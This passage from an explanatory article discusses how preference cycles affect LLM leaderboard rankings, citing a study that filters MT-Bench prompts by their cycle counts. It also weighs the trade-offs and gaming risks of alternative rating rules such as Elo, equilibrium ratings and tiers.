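However, a single wrong result could leave every model tied. Suppose each of ten models beats all the models below it, except that the last one beats the first. You can then follow arrows from any model to any other, so one result out of 45 ties all ten. Agrawal and colleagues assume that every comparison has one fixed answer, which lets them infer many results without making those comparisons. An operator with noisy votes would first need to establish which arrows are reliable.

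### When to remove a cycle

Huang and colleagues take the opposite approach and discard prompts that produce many cycles. They had GPT-5.2 write four paraphrases of each of the 80 questions in MT-Bench. With the originals, this made 400 prompts, 50 in each of eight categories. An AI judge compared the answers of 20 models to each prompt, in all 190 pairings. The researchers then counted the cycles of three or four models on each prompt. In each category, they kept the 25 prompts with the fewest cycles and fitted Bradley–Terry ratings to samples of 20 of those prompts.

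They compared the results with Arena's ranking for the same or most similar category. The table shows the average distances converted to rank correlations, where 1 means an identical order.

| method | GPT-5 as judge | M-Prometheus-14B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompts with the fewest cycles** | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| **All prompts, counting models beaten** | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| **All prompts, Bradley–Terry** | 0.86 | 0.83 |
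| **Original wording only** | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| **Two most consistent versions of each question** | 0.86 | 0.85 |

Filtering helped on average, but only a little more than counting how many opponents each model beat. In the bottom row, where the researchers kept two versions of every question, filtering with GPT-5 as the judge no longer beat the unfiltered Bradley–Terry ranking. With that judge, filtering seems to have helped by dropping whole questions rather than badly worded versions of them. Dropping whole questions could remove subjects on which the models are close or hard to judge.

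The comparison with Arena can't show that the discarded cycles were errors. Arena also ranks models in a single order for each category, so a method that removes evidence against a single order may match it better for that reason alone. Huang and colleagues warn that consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. For example, a judge that always prefers longer answers could produce no cycles. They add that if preferences really are cyclic, the ranking only approximates them.

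Whether to keep a cycle depends on where it appears.

| where the cycle appears | most likely cause | what an operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| **One judge's verdicts on the same answers to one prompt** | the judge | reverse the order of the answers, try another judge, or drop the prompt |
| **Only in a small sample** | chance | collect more results |
| **When combining different tasks or users** | different strengths or tastes | keep it and publish separate rankings |
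| **After many games with fixed rules** | strategy | keep it and publish a tier or the head-to-head results |

A leaderboard operator could use Huang and colleagues' filter to remove inconsistent verdicts on individual prompts, then use tiers for any cycle that remains in the totals. If a cycle arises because each model is best at a different kind of prompt, it reflects real differences between the models. It appears only when results are combined across prompts, so the filter would keep all the prompts.

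### The costs of a new rule

Elo ratings are easy to use because a lead translates into a win probability, at least when the ratings fit the results. A deviation rating of −10 has no such meaning for someone choosing a model, and a four-way tie doesn't help them decide which of the four to try. Equilibrium weights can also shift when a leaderboard adds a new model, so an existing model's rating may change even though its answers haven't.

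An operator could reduce these problems by publishing scores for each task and letting readers set their own weights. The company that mostly needs coding could then see X's 16-point lead over Y. But most readers would probably keep the default weights, so developers would still train towards those.

Each rule would also give developers something new to exploit. Copies of a prompt don't affect equilibrium ratings, but a single unusual prompt that separates the leading models can carry a lot of weight. A developer could look for a task to submit that only its own model does well. Local stability guarantees a place in the top five to any model that is the favourite of just over 20% of users, even if everyone else dislikes it. That rewards useful specialists, but also models that flatter one group. With tiers, a weak model could join the top group by learning to beat only the leader, provided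 the leader also beats a model that beats the weak one.

Equilibrium ratings are the only option with some evidence about how developers might respond. It comes from the simulation in which these ratings kept the models' skills varied, but that simulation drew new prompts at random rather than from developers trying to help their own models.
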